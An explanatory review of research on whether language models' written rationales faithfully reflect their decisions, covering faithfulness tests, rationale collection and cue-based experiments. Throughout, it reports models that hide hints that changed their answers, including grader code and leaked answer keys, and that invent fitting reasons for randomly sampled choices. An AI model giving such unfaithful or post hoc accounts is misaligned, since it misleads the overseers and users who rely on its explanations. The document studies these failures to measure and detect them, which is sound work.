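# Language models' stated rationales as evidence about their decisions: testing faithfulness and validating labels

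## Deciding what a rationale is supposed to show

A rationale is text in which a language model gives reasons for a decision. Researchers now collect rationales in bulk by having a model play an economic game, assess a patient or choose a side in a moral dilemma, then asking it to explain its choice in writing. A classifier, often a second language model, sorts each rationale into a category such as fairness or self-interest, and the researchers report how often each category appears. These frequencies describe what the model wrote, though they can look like findings about how it decides. A model can write "because it is fair" even if fairness played no part in the computation behind its decision.

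Much published work overlooks this gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected the 1,000 most recent papers up to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. They had GPT-4o grade how heavily each paper relied on that text. It judged that 217 of the papers based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately reports the model's computation. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o worked from excerpts.

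### How a model comes to write reasons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is. The system picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the lengthened sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write one step as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the user's prompt, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Nothing except the sequence passes from one step to the next. (Working systems do store intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens.) Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word before each reset. Such a person would leave notes, in whatever form helped the next round. The notes would omit much of what went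 on in the person's head, and an onlooker could easily misread them.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer, either because the prompt asks for step-by-step work or because the model was trained to produce it. The trace is already in the sequence when the model reaches the answer, so it can influence the answer, and it often improves it. When an explanation is requested afterwards, the model instead continues a sequence made up of the question, the answer and a request for reasons. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that producing this explanation is just another run of the model, and calls the result an "exoplanation". Such an explanation need not be accurate, but the argument does not rule out that it could be. As Levy and colleagues note, the model rebuilds the same internal states each time it reads the same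 tokens, so a later run could in principle draw on the states that led to the answer.

Both kinds of text can read well and still describe the computation inaccurately. Training rewards correct answers and prose that people find helpful, and neither requires an accurate description of what happened inside the model. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, also works along many paths at once, while prose describes one step after another. Barez and colleagues argue that a single narrative can therefore capture at most one of several paths that mattered. Sometimes the mismatch is visible in the text, as when a model gives the long side of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change and gets the right answer. Models can also settle on an answer long before they stop writing, as in work by Boppana and colleagues cited in *Legibility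 is Not Interpretability* (2026).

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms, plausibility and faithfulness, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it has legal consequences and the judge has no reason to doubt it.

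Asking readers whether a rationale seems right can therefore only measure plausibility, since they need the rationale precisely because they don't already know how the model decided. The same is true when a language model judges the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather identify the models, tasks and inputs for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

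Psychologists had already found this problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which some feature of the situation changed what participants did, but the participants did not identify it as a cause. They proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes are plausible, not by remembering the process behind it, and that their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

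In later experiments on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. They objected in only 13% of these trials. Some justified the choice with features that only the substituted photograph had, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. But people may notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerised versions with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person objected, and participants often failed to report swaps that they had noticed. So a person's account can omit something that the person knew. These findings don't transfer directly to language models, but they show that readily given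 reasons can be weak evidence of how a decision was made.

### Four claims about one rationale

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, cooperating can score more because the other player can retaliate against defection. In an invented example, a prompt describes a ten-round game, and a model cooperates in the first round and gives this rationale: "I choose to cooperate. We have nine more rounds to play, and if I defect now the other player will stop cooperating with me."

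A researcher might draw any of four conclusions, in rising order of strength:

- Content: the text gives the remaining rounds as a reason for cooperating.
- Prediction: the text helps an observer predict what the model will do in other games.
- Influence: writing the text affected the choice.
- Cause: the prospect of further rounds caused the model to cooperate.

Supporting the content claim requires only the text and a rule for reading it. The rule has to separate rationales that merely mention the nine rounds from those that give them as the reason for the choice, and different readers have to apply it in the same way. Because this evidence doesn't involve the model's workings, even a very large set of well-labelled rationales would support only a statement about how the model justifies cooperation.

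To test the prediction claim, the researcher needs new decisions from the model. The rationale suggests that the model would defect in a one-round game, and perhaps in the tenth round of this game. An observer who has read the rationale should predict those choices better than one who knows only the set-up and the first move. Without this comparison the test shows little, because anyone who knows the game might make the same predictions without reading the rationale.

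To test the influence claim, the researcher deletes or rewrites the rationale's sentence about the nine rounds and lets the model choose again. This test makes sense only for a reasoning trace, because a rationale written after the choice could not have affected it.

If the choice does change, the text affected it, but not necessarily in the way an English reader would assume. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, a sequence in which a fixed rule computes each term from the earlier ones. A program that writes out one term at a time needs the 14 to compute 42, yet hardly anyone would say the list explains how the program arrived at 42, because the rule doesn't appear in it. The program would work equally well if it added ten to every number it wrote, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and corrected for this internally at each step, but a reader would misunderstand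 every entry.

To support the causal claim, the researcher has to change the supposed cause, running the same prompt many times with ten rounds and many times with one, and compare how often the model cooperates. If the rate doesn't change, the rationale is probably wrong about this model. If the model cooperates less with one round, the number of rounds matters, which supports much of the claim but not all of it. Descriptions of repeated games may go together with cooperation in the training data, and fear of retaliation may have no role. Another version of the prompt could state that the other player follows a fixed list of moves and cannot respond. A model that acts on the stated reason should then defect.

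Even this does not show what else contributed. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Some researchers therefore intervene inside the model. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for internal concepts that are active both when a model reasons in writing and when it answers directly, then suppress those concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer drops. They conclude that only a causal test, not a match between the text and the model's internal representations, can show whether the concepts drive the answer.

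The four claims rise in strength, but a stronger one does not always include a weaker one. A rationale written after the choice may name the true cause without having influenced the choice. Conversely, a trace may influence the choice but give a false reason for it, as when deleting the trace turns cooperation into defection even though the model cooperates just as often in single-round games. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out what a trace would need to avoid both faults. The prompt should affect the answer only through the trace. The trace must carry enough information to determine the answer (sufficiency) and leave the prompt with little to add (completeness), and altering the trace must alter the answer (necessity). In the example, the word "partner" in the instructions might bypass the trace if it made the model more likely to cooperate but the trace never mentioned it.

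### What rationales are worth

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) takes the strictest position. It discusses models that explain human decisions, such as why a person turned down a gamble, rather than their own, but its argument applies to both because it concerns what the evidence can distinguish. Suppose a system has one component that predicts choices from whatever correlations work, and another that sees the predicted choice and adds a psychologically literate reason for it. The system would do well on accuracy and plausibility, but its reasons would not track where the choice came from. If a study's results would look the same for this system, they cannot show that a model explains decisions. The prisoner's dilemma rationale is open to this objection because the prospect of future rounds is the textbook reason for cooperating, so the second component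 would supply it whatever had produced the choice.

Wang would therefore credit models for predictions, coherent rationales, and hypotheses worth testing. To credit a model with explanation, a study must also state what the model's account is supposed to track, use evidence suited to that target, show that a model that only produces plausible accounts would have failed the test, and limit its claim to the setting it tested.

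According to Wang, the strongest opposing view is that an accurate prediction with a plausible reason already deserves to be called an explanation. A related objection is that researchers use human reports even though these are selective and often composed after the fact. Wang answers that cognitive scientists treat such reports as data that need checking, and the paper asks for the same treatment of models' reports. That seems right, but it is harder to say when the checking may stop. Wang sets no thresholds and asks only that a study address the rival accounts that its own design makes plausible. Someone can always think of another rival account, so much depends on the judgement of authors and reviewers. A reader who demands full proof will end up with the all-or-nothing standard that Jacovi and Goldberg thought no explanation could meet.

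Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) start from accountability in *Follow the Norm*. On the theory they adopt, an accountable official must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum judges the explanation and cannot see the official's mental processes. The paper extends this to models, treating them as "proxy actors" without ascribing moral agency to them. An account composed after the decision still counts, and an auditor can ask whether it is consistent and whether its grounds are acceptable.

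Their experiment gives the argument some support. They further trained three mid-sized models, either on everyday rules about fairness and cheating or on inverted versions of those rules, and gave them dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal information. With no steering instruction, the original version of Llama 3.2 cited safety rules or professional limits in 40% of its rationales and moral principles in another 40%. The version trained on inverted rules cited self-interested reasons in 85%. Each condition had only about twenty rationales, which two people sorted by hand, but the shift is large. An auditor could conclude from it that the training data changed how the model justifies itself, even if none of the rationales were faithful.

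Judging a rationale only as an account becomes a problem when the forum wants to act on it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) share much of the sympathy for rationales as arguments that people can weigh for themselves, but insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". A regulator who forbids a consideration because the rationales cite it will achieve nothing if it never affected the decisions. Some of the results in *Follow the Norm* support this concern. The models trained on inverted rules gave the most explicit and consistent justifications, which Nguyen and colleagues consider harder to contest than muddled ones, and a model's recognition of a moral rule in its rationale did not predict that it would follow the rule. Nguyen and colleagues also write that an audit of rationales lets regulators reconstruct a system's logic,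 and that identical actions can stem from opposed motives. Those are claims about causes, but the accountability argument only supports judging the rationale as an account and provides no evidence about motives.

A third group of researchers values rationales for what they let an observer foresee. In the experiments of Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, must then guess how the first will answer for a similar case that differs in one or two recorded features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

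gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The argument for this approach is that people want explanations largely to know what to expect, and it directly tests whether explanations help them do so. It measures the degree of faithfulness rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. It also doesn't depend on planting misleading hints in the prompt, which newer models follow less often.

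But a rationale may help a predictor for reasons unrelated to how the model decided. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. They emphasise the difference, which was positive in all five families, as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The small size of the difference is at least as important, since roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the text came from a model that had no part in the decision. The models may decide in similar ways, so that an outsider's account is often accurate too. Or any sensible case for the answer may help a predictor, in which case the outside model plays the same role as Wang's narrator. The prediction scores do not distinguish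 these two possibilities, so they cannot by themselves establish that the stated reason caused the decision.

The gain is also an average, and for the models whose rates the paper lists, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. Moral dilemmas of this type produced the lowest gain of the seven datasets, 6.0% against 42.8% for diabetes, so a researcher who studies moral choices should not count on rationales being as predictive as they are in medical classification.

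## Collecting rationales without changing the decision

A request for reasons becomes part of the model's input and can change its decision. If it does, the rationale is for a decision the model would not otherwise have made, and the four claims about a rationale apply only to that decision.

### Before or after the answer

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, used a survey on affordable housing to test the effect of putting an explanation before or after the choice. Each prompt described an American with a given party and housing situation. Answering as that person, the model stated its support for a housing project and how it would vote on it, once with the project an eighth of a mile from home and once at two miles. All four answers used a four-point scale. The researchers ran 90 sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the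 choice and then a brief explanation, and the explanation and then the choice. For each model, this gave 360 comparisons between each explanation format and the choice-only format.

| Model | Choices changed, explanation first | Of all choices: less supportive | Of all choices: more supportive | Choices changed, explanation second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 18.3% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
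| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Gemma's result can't be chance, since every changed answer moved towards opposition, nearly always by one step. Phi's result is harder to interpret. Its changes almost cancelled out, so comparing average support would have shown almost no effect. Its answers also differed in 20.6% of cases when the explanation came after the answer and so couldn't have affected it. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so part of Phi's 29.7% is probably noise.

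The order also changed the reasons the models gave. In a keyword count, explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. Phi's explanations also mentioned uncertainty 27 points more often when they came first. A researcher measuring how often each model "considers" distance would therefore get a different result from each format.

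*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) found that models gave inconsistent answers when the prompt reversed the order of answer and reasoning. The type of model also seems to matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles and asked for no explanation, one sentence or a mathematical explanation. The choices of conversational models shifted with the request. Asking for one sentence moved most of them towards the gamble with the higher average payoff, while asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed that shift. More than half of the reasoning models, which had training in mathematical reasoning, barely changed, perhaps because they already reason at length whatever the prompt requests. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shifted much as the conversational models did, so stability needs checking for each model.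 The study did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it.

A rationale written before the decision can be tested for its influence on that decision, but it describes only decisions made with a rationale. This is a serious drawback if the researcher wants to explain choices that the model makes directly, but it doesn't matter if the system under study always reasons before it answers.

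### Measuring the change with a matched arm

To find out whether asking for reasons changed the decision, the researcher needs a matched arm, a set of runs with the same prompts but no request for reasons. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) has suitable wording for both arms. In one, the model is instructed to reply with only the letter of its choice, and in the other, to think step by step and end with a fixed sentence that names the choice. With a reasoning model, the letter-only instruction removes the visible text but may leave hidden reasoning in place, so the researcher should turn reasoning off where possible, or at least record the setting.

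Counting changed answers is not enough, because a model that samples at random will sometimes disagree with itself. Suppose it picks option A with probability p in the choice-only arm and q in the rationale arm. Two independent runs, one from each arm, disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a model chooses A with probability 0.8 both with and without the request for a rationale, the request has no effect, yet 32% of the answers differ. A second choice-only run would reveal this noise, but subtracting it from the disagreement between the arms can hide a real effect. If the request raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, the arms disagree half the time, and so do two choice-only runs. It is better to run each prompt many times in each arm and compare how often the model chooses A, prompt by prompt, since opposite shifts on different prompts can cancel in an overall average.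 Cai and colleagues ran each prompt once per format, so the noise in Phi's results is hard to separate from the effect.

Turning off random sampling removes the noise but shows only the most likely answer in each arm, so it would miss a fall in that answer's probability from 95% to 60%.

### The same completion or a later turn

A researcher who wants the answer before the reasons can request both in one completion or ask for the reasons in the next turn. In a single completion, the instruction to explain is already in the prompt when the model chooses, and it may affect the choice. With a later turn, the prompt for the decision can be identical to the one in the choice-only arm, so the request for reasons cannot have affected the answer. In a game of several rounds, asking for reasons in a copy of the conversation keeps the explanation out of the history that the model reads in the next round.

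The drawback is that the model is explaining an answer it reads in the transcript, which may have been picked by chance. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript and internal state, so the models could not have stored a different choice in each run. When later asked which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. Once a randomly sampled choice was in the transcript, the models stuck to it in about 99% of runs and gave explanations that fitted it. In a control, the prompt supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, and the models repeated that reason. A model can therefore report a reason that is in its context, but it can also produce one for a choice that was sampled at random.

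Sampling limits what a rationale written after the answer can explain. If a model gives cooperation a 60% chance and defection 40%, and defection is sampled, the rationale may correctly describe what made defection fairly likely, but it cannot explain why the model defected rather than cooperated on this run, because that was random.

The model may also have lost its reasoning trace by the time someone asks for its rationale. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide written for o3 and o4-mini, the system discards the reasoning after each turn and keeps only the visible input and output. Anthropic's system lets developers pass the reasoning back in encrypted form. Whether a later explanation can draw on the trace therefore depends on the service.

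Models also tend to stand by their earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found this tendency when a model saw its original answer, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. The experiment did not measure explanations, but it is a reason to expect a later rationale to defend the choice, and to give little weight to a model saying it would choose the same again.

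### Full traces and summaries

Researchers cannot see the trace of many commercial models. Anthropic states in its documentation that the reasoning text it returns is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Many of its models return an empty field by default. A different model writes the summary, according to Anthropic's guide to building with extended thinking, *使用擴展思考進行構建*. OpenAI also shows only summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the displayed summary.

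A label on such a summary describes what the summarising model kept. If the summary doesn't mention fairness, the model may still have discussed it at length in the trace, and the researcher can't check. Some summaries are also missing. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes this as expected behaviour for o3, particularly when the request gives the model access to tools. A study of agents that use tools could therefore lose summaries in the cases it is meant to examine.

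Open-weight models are the safer choice for claims about the reasoning trace itself, because researchers can run them on their own computers and save the full output. Researchers who have only summaries of the trace can still report how often the summaries mention a factor, as long as they state that their data are summaries.

### Free text or a list of reasons

Reasons are easier to count in a list, but the format can interfere with the decision. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that models did worse when they had to produce structured output, such as text in named fields, before they finished reasoning. Performance recovered whenever they reasoned freely first, and models with spare capacity did no worse in either case. The tasks were mathematical, so the size of any effect on moral or economic choices is unknown.

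A ready-made list of reasons can also introduce a consideration the model might not have raised, such as fairness, if the model reads the list before choosing. A model asked for three reasons will usually give three, however many mattered. It is safer to collect free-text reasons after the choice and sort them into categories in a separate step. This also preserves the original wording, so others can check the sorting.

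### Rationales for actions from another source

A rationale written in the same completion as an answer may still not match the action recorded in the data. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, that decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Some runs included adversaries that always dismissed. The other agents, called "honest," each wrote an answer and then a one-sentence reason. The action that counted came from a separate step, in which a program drew one of the two options at random using the probabilities the model gave them.

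The drawn action contradicted the written rationale in 27.2% of 92,874 honest decisions in the arm where agents could see one another's reasons, and in 3.3% of 51,482 in the arm where reasons were hidden. The program discarded these rationales. In the visible arm, the model then wrote a new rationale to fit the drawn action in 11.0% of decisions, and another 16.2% of decisions had no rationale.

The new rationales are evidence only of how the model justifies an action. The program had already made the draw and, in these cases, the model had first argued for the opposite action. The surviving rationales, about 73% of the total, also played no part in the draw, which used probabilities from before the model wrote its reason. A rationale could still describe what shaped those probabilities, but showing that would require other evidence, such as the effect of changing the alert. Magistrali and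 Shani call the regenerated texts post hoc justifications. They wanted to know how visible reasons affect other agents, which did not require the texts to be faithful.

Deleting the contradictory texts leaves gaps that are a problem even for a study of justification. Contradictions are most likely when the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the deletions remove a disproportionate number of close decisions.

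In other studies, the recorded action has come from the parser, the program that extracts a choice from the model's output. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models. Some models had used the entire 1,024-token output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the parser filled in a fixed move without marking it as filled in. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that move was defection, and it made up 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 recorded moves. In a bluffing game, the parser supplied 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280. In an auction it entered the bid that game theory recommends, so Kimi K2 appeared to bid perfectly even though 88.8% of its responses were unusable.

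The false moves distorted the results for other models too. Beating opponents whose moves came from the parser raised the remaining models' ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stayed between 89% and 95% among valid responses, though the false moves had made it seem to fall to 76%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew Kimi K2's entire strategic profile and a reported trade-off between two abilities. They also found a separate error that had turned missing data into zeros, making it look as if rewording the prompt stopped models from bluffing. In the corrected data, rewording left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59% and raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%.

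If someone had then asked Kimi K2 to explain its defections, the transcript would have contained moves it never made, and Shkolnikov's results suggest it would have explained them anyway.

### What to log

Pechon-Elkins and Chun could repair their data because they had kept the raw transcripts. They now count a move as valid only if it matches the one that the raw output contains. The cases above point to the following record for each decision:

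| What to record | What it allows a reader to check |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, model version, sampling and reasoning settings, token limit | Whether the arms differ only in the request for reasons |
| Raw output, including empty output, and why it stopped | Whether the model made the recorded choice |
| Order of hidden reasoning, answer and rationale, and the turn of each | Whether the rationale could have influenced the choice |
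| Source of the action: the model's text, a separate draw or a parser default | Whether the rationale and the action belong together |
| Status of the rationale: original, regenerated, summary or missing, with any discarded version | Which texts the researcher can label, and as what |
| Each exclusion and its reason, with totals for each condition | Whether the remaining cases still represent the original design |

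The token limit is worth testing in a trial run, because hidden reasoning can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

Totals for each condition matter because failures tend to cluster. When Cai and colleagues varied the questions that came before the housing items, Mistral 7B completed only 171 of 720 sessions. Of the 180 matched sets, 29 were complete in all four conditions, and all 29 described Democrats, so an analysis limited to complete sets would have lost two of the three party groups.

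Missing rationales also make any count of reasons uncertain. Suppose 100 decisions yield 70 rationales, and half of those, 35, cite fairness. The share for all 100 decisions could be from 35%, if none of the missing rationales would have cited fairness, to 65%, if all of them would have. In Magistrali and Shani's visible arm, where 16.2% of decisions had no rationale, the same calculation gives a range 16.2 percentage points wide for every category, even if the labels contain no errors.

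## Testing rationales by changing the input

A reader can't tell from a rationale what it leaves out. To find an omission, a researcher has to know of something that affected the decision. The simplest way is to add something to the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

### The cue test

A cue is an addition to a prompt that pushes the answer in a known direction, such as a hint or a user's opinion. The cue test has four steps:

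1. Ask the model a question without the cue.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the influenced cases, in which the answer moved to the one the cue suggested.
4. Count how many rationales in those cases acknowledge the cue.

For example, a model might answer B to a chemistry question, but C when the prompt also includes a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If its reasons for C are all about chemistry, they probably omit what changed the answer.

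The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased prompts by attributing an answer to an authority, or by arranging worked examples so that the answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned these features.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the harder GPQA. They used six kinds of hint: someone's opinion (sycophancy), a claim that the model had chosen this option before (consistency), a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, grading code that revealed the expected answer, and an answer from unauthorised access to a system. When a hint influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

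Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge matters, since a second classifier raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same cases. Acknowledgement rates therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so comparing them across studies is risky.

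The result also depends on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces in Young's study referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces and none of the final answers referred to it. A researcher who sees only the final answers might conclude that this model never acknowledges hints.

### Correcting for chance

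Some cases are counted as influenced by the cue only because random sampling sometimes produces the hinted option. Even with sampling turned off, adding any sentence to the prompt can change a close decision. The test then counts a rationale that doesn't mention the cue as an omission, even though the cue's content didn't influence the answer.

If 4% of answers would switch to the hinted option by chance, and 24% switch when the hint is present, the hint accounts for the other 20 points. The share of influenced cases that are due to it is

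(24 − 4) ÷ 24 ≈ 83%

A fully candid model would acknowledge the hint only in those cases, so it would score about 83%. Dividing the observed rate by 0.83 corrects for this, raising an observed 50% to 60%.

The researcher still needs to estimate the chance rate. Chen and colleagues estimated it from answers that moved to options the hint had not suggested. With four options, an answer that starts at A under a hint towards C could also move to B or D. If 8% of answers do that, and chance switches fall evenly across the options, then about 4% will reach C by chance. An even split is a strong assumption. It fails when one wrong option is especially plausible, and it fails badly when the hint points to the correct answer, because a model that gets a question wrong once may well get it right on a second attempt without help. Running the unhinted prompt several more times gives a more direct estimate.

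Young did not correct for chance switches, but the published counts allow a rough correction. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs, and all the hints for a given question pointed to the same wrong option. The visual hint, which only moved that option to the top of the list, produced 186 influenced cases. The last column below shows the corrected figures if all 186 were chance switches and chance produced as many under every other hint.

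| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged | Acknowledged, after rough correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 80% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |

The order stays the same, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks by about a fifth. The consistency hint changed few answers, so chance switches could make up more than a quarter of its cases. A weak cue will tend to have a lower measured acknowledgment rate than a strong one, even if the model is equally likely to mention either cue when it changes the answer.

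Another approach is to make chance switches rare. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by accident, and keeps only those the model answered correctly without the hint.

### Newer models and false credit

The cue test counts only the cases where a model fails to mention a cue it used. A model that ended every rationale with "I relied on the user's suggestion" would score 100%, though readers couldn't learn from its statements when it had used the suggestion. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore also counted the cases where a model credited information it hadn't used. They gave eleven frontier models factual questions with a user's suggested answer, and required each response to end with a line naming the information the model had relied on, or "none".

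Zhou and colleagues tested whether the suggestion influenced the model by collecting four more answers to each question without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present and at most once in the four runs without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer when it was present, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They dropped the cases in between. This test is stricter than a single comparison run, but it doesn't rule out chance. A model that gives the suggested answer a quarter of the time without the suggestion has a 74% probability of giving it at most once in four runs.

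Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, which would make it the most candid model on an ordinary cue test, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. Balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential cases credited + share of non-influential cases not credited) ÷ 2

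GPT-5.5 scores (0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.66, the best of the eleven models. GPT-5 mini scores (0.71 + 0.35) ÷ 2 = 0.53, and guessing gives 0.50. These results are for a closing statement in the final answer, so they can't be compared directly with rates for reasoning traces.

Zhou and colleagues also trained smaller models on their own responses, correcting only the last line. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained it to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 on the reasoning, but its score on the final answer stayed at 0.50.

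A high score on this measure can also be misleading. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. But the rule gives the user no information beyond that agreement, which they can already see. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule does no better than guessing. Their trained models could still distinguish the suggestions that had influenced the answer from those that had not.

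### Reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might handle a leaked answer key differently from the inputs it gets in normal use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without planting hints. They told models to think step by step and asked them pairs of questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" The correct answer to exactly one question in each pair is yes, so a model that answers no to both contradicts itself.

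One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the published example, its rationale compared the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, the rationale was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either rationale might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that something else affected the answer. Neither mentions the order of the two names.

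The full study covered 15 models and 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

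GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret this pattern as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards an answer and then writes an argument for it. They acknowledge that a change in wording might instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case the rationale might accurately describe a decision based on bad facts. For the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs contained inconsistent facts but used the same argument, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18%, the argument changed but the facts were consistent, as in the river example. Differences in recall cannot explain that 18%, but they could explain many of the other pairs, so the headline rates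 are probably better read as rates of suspicious inconsistency.

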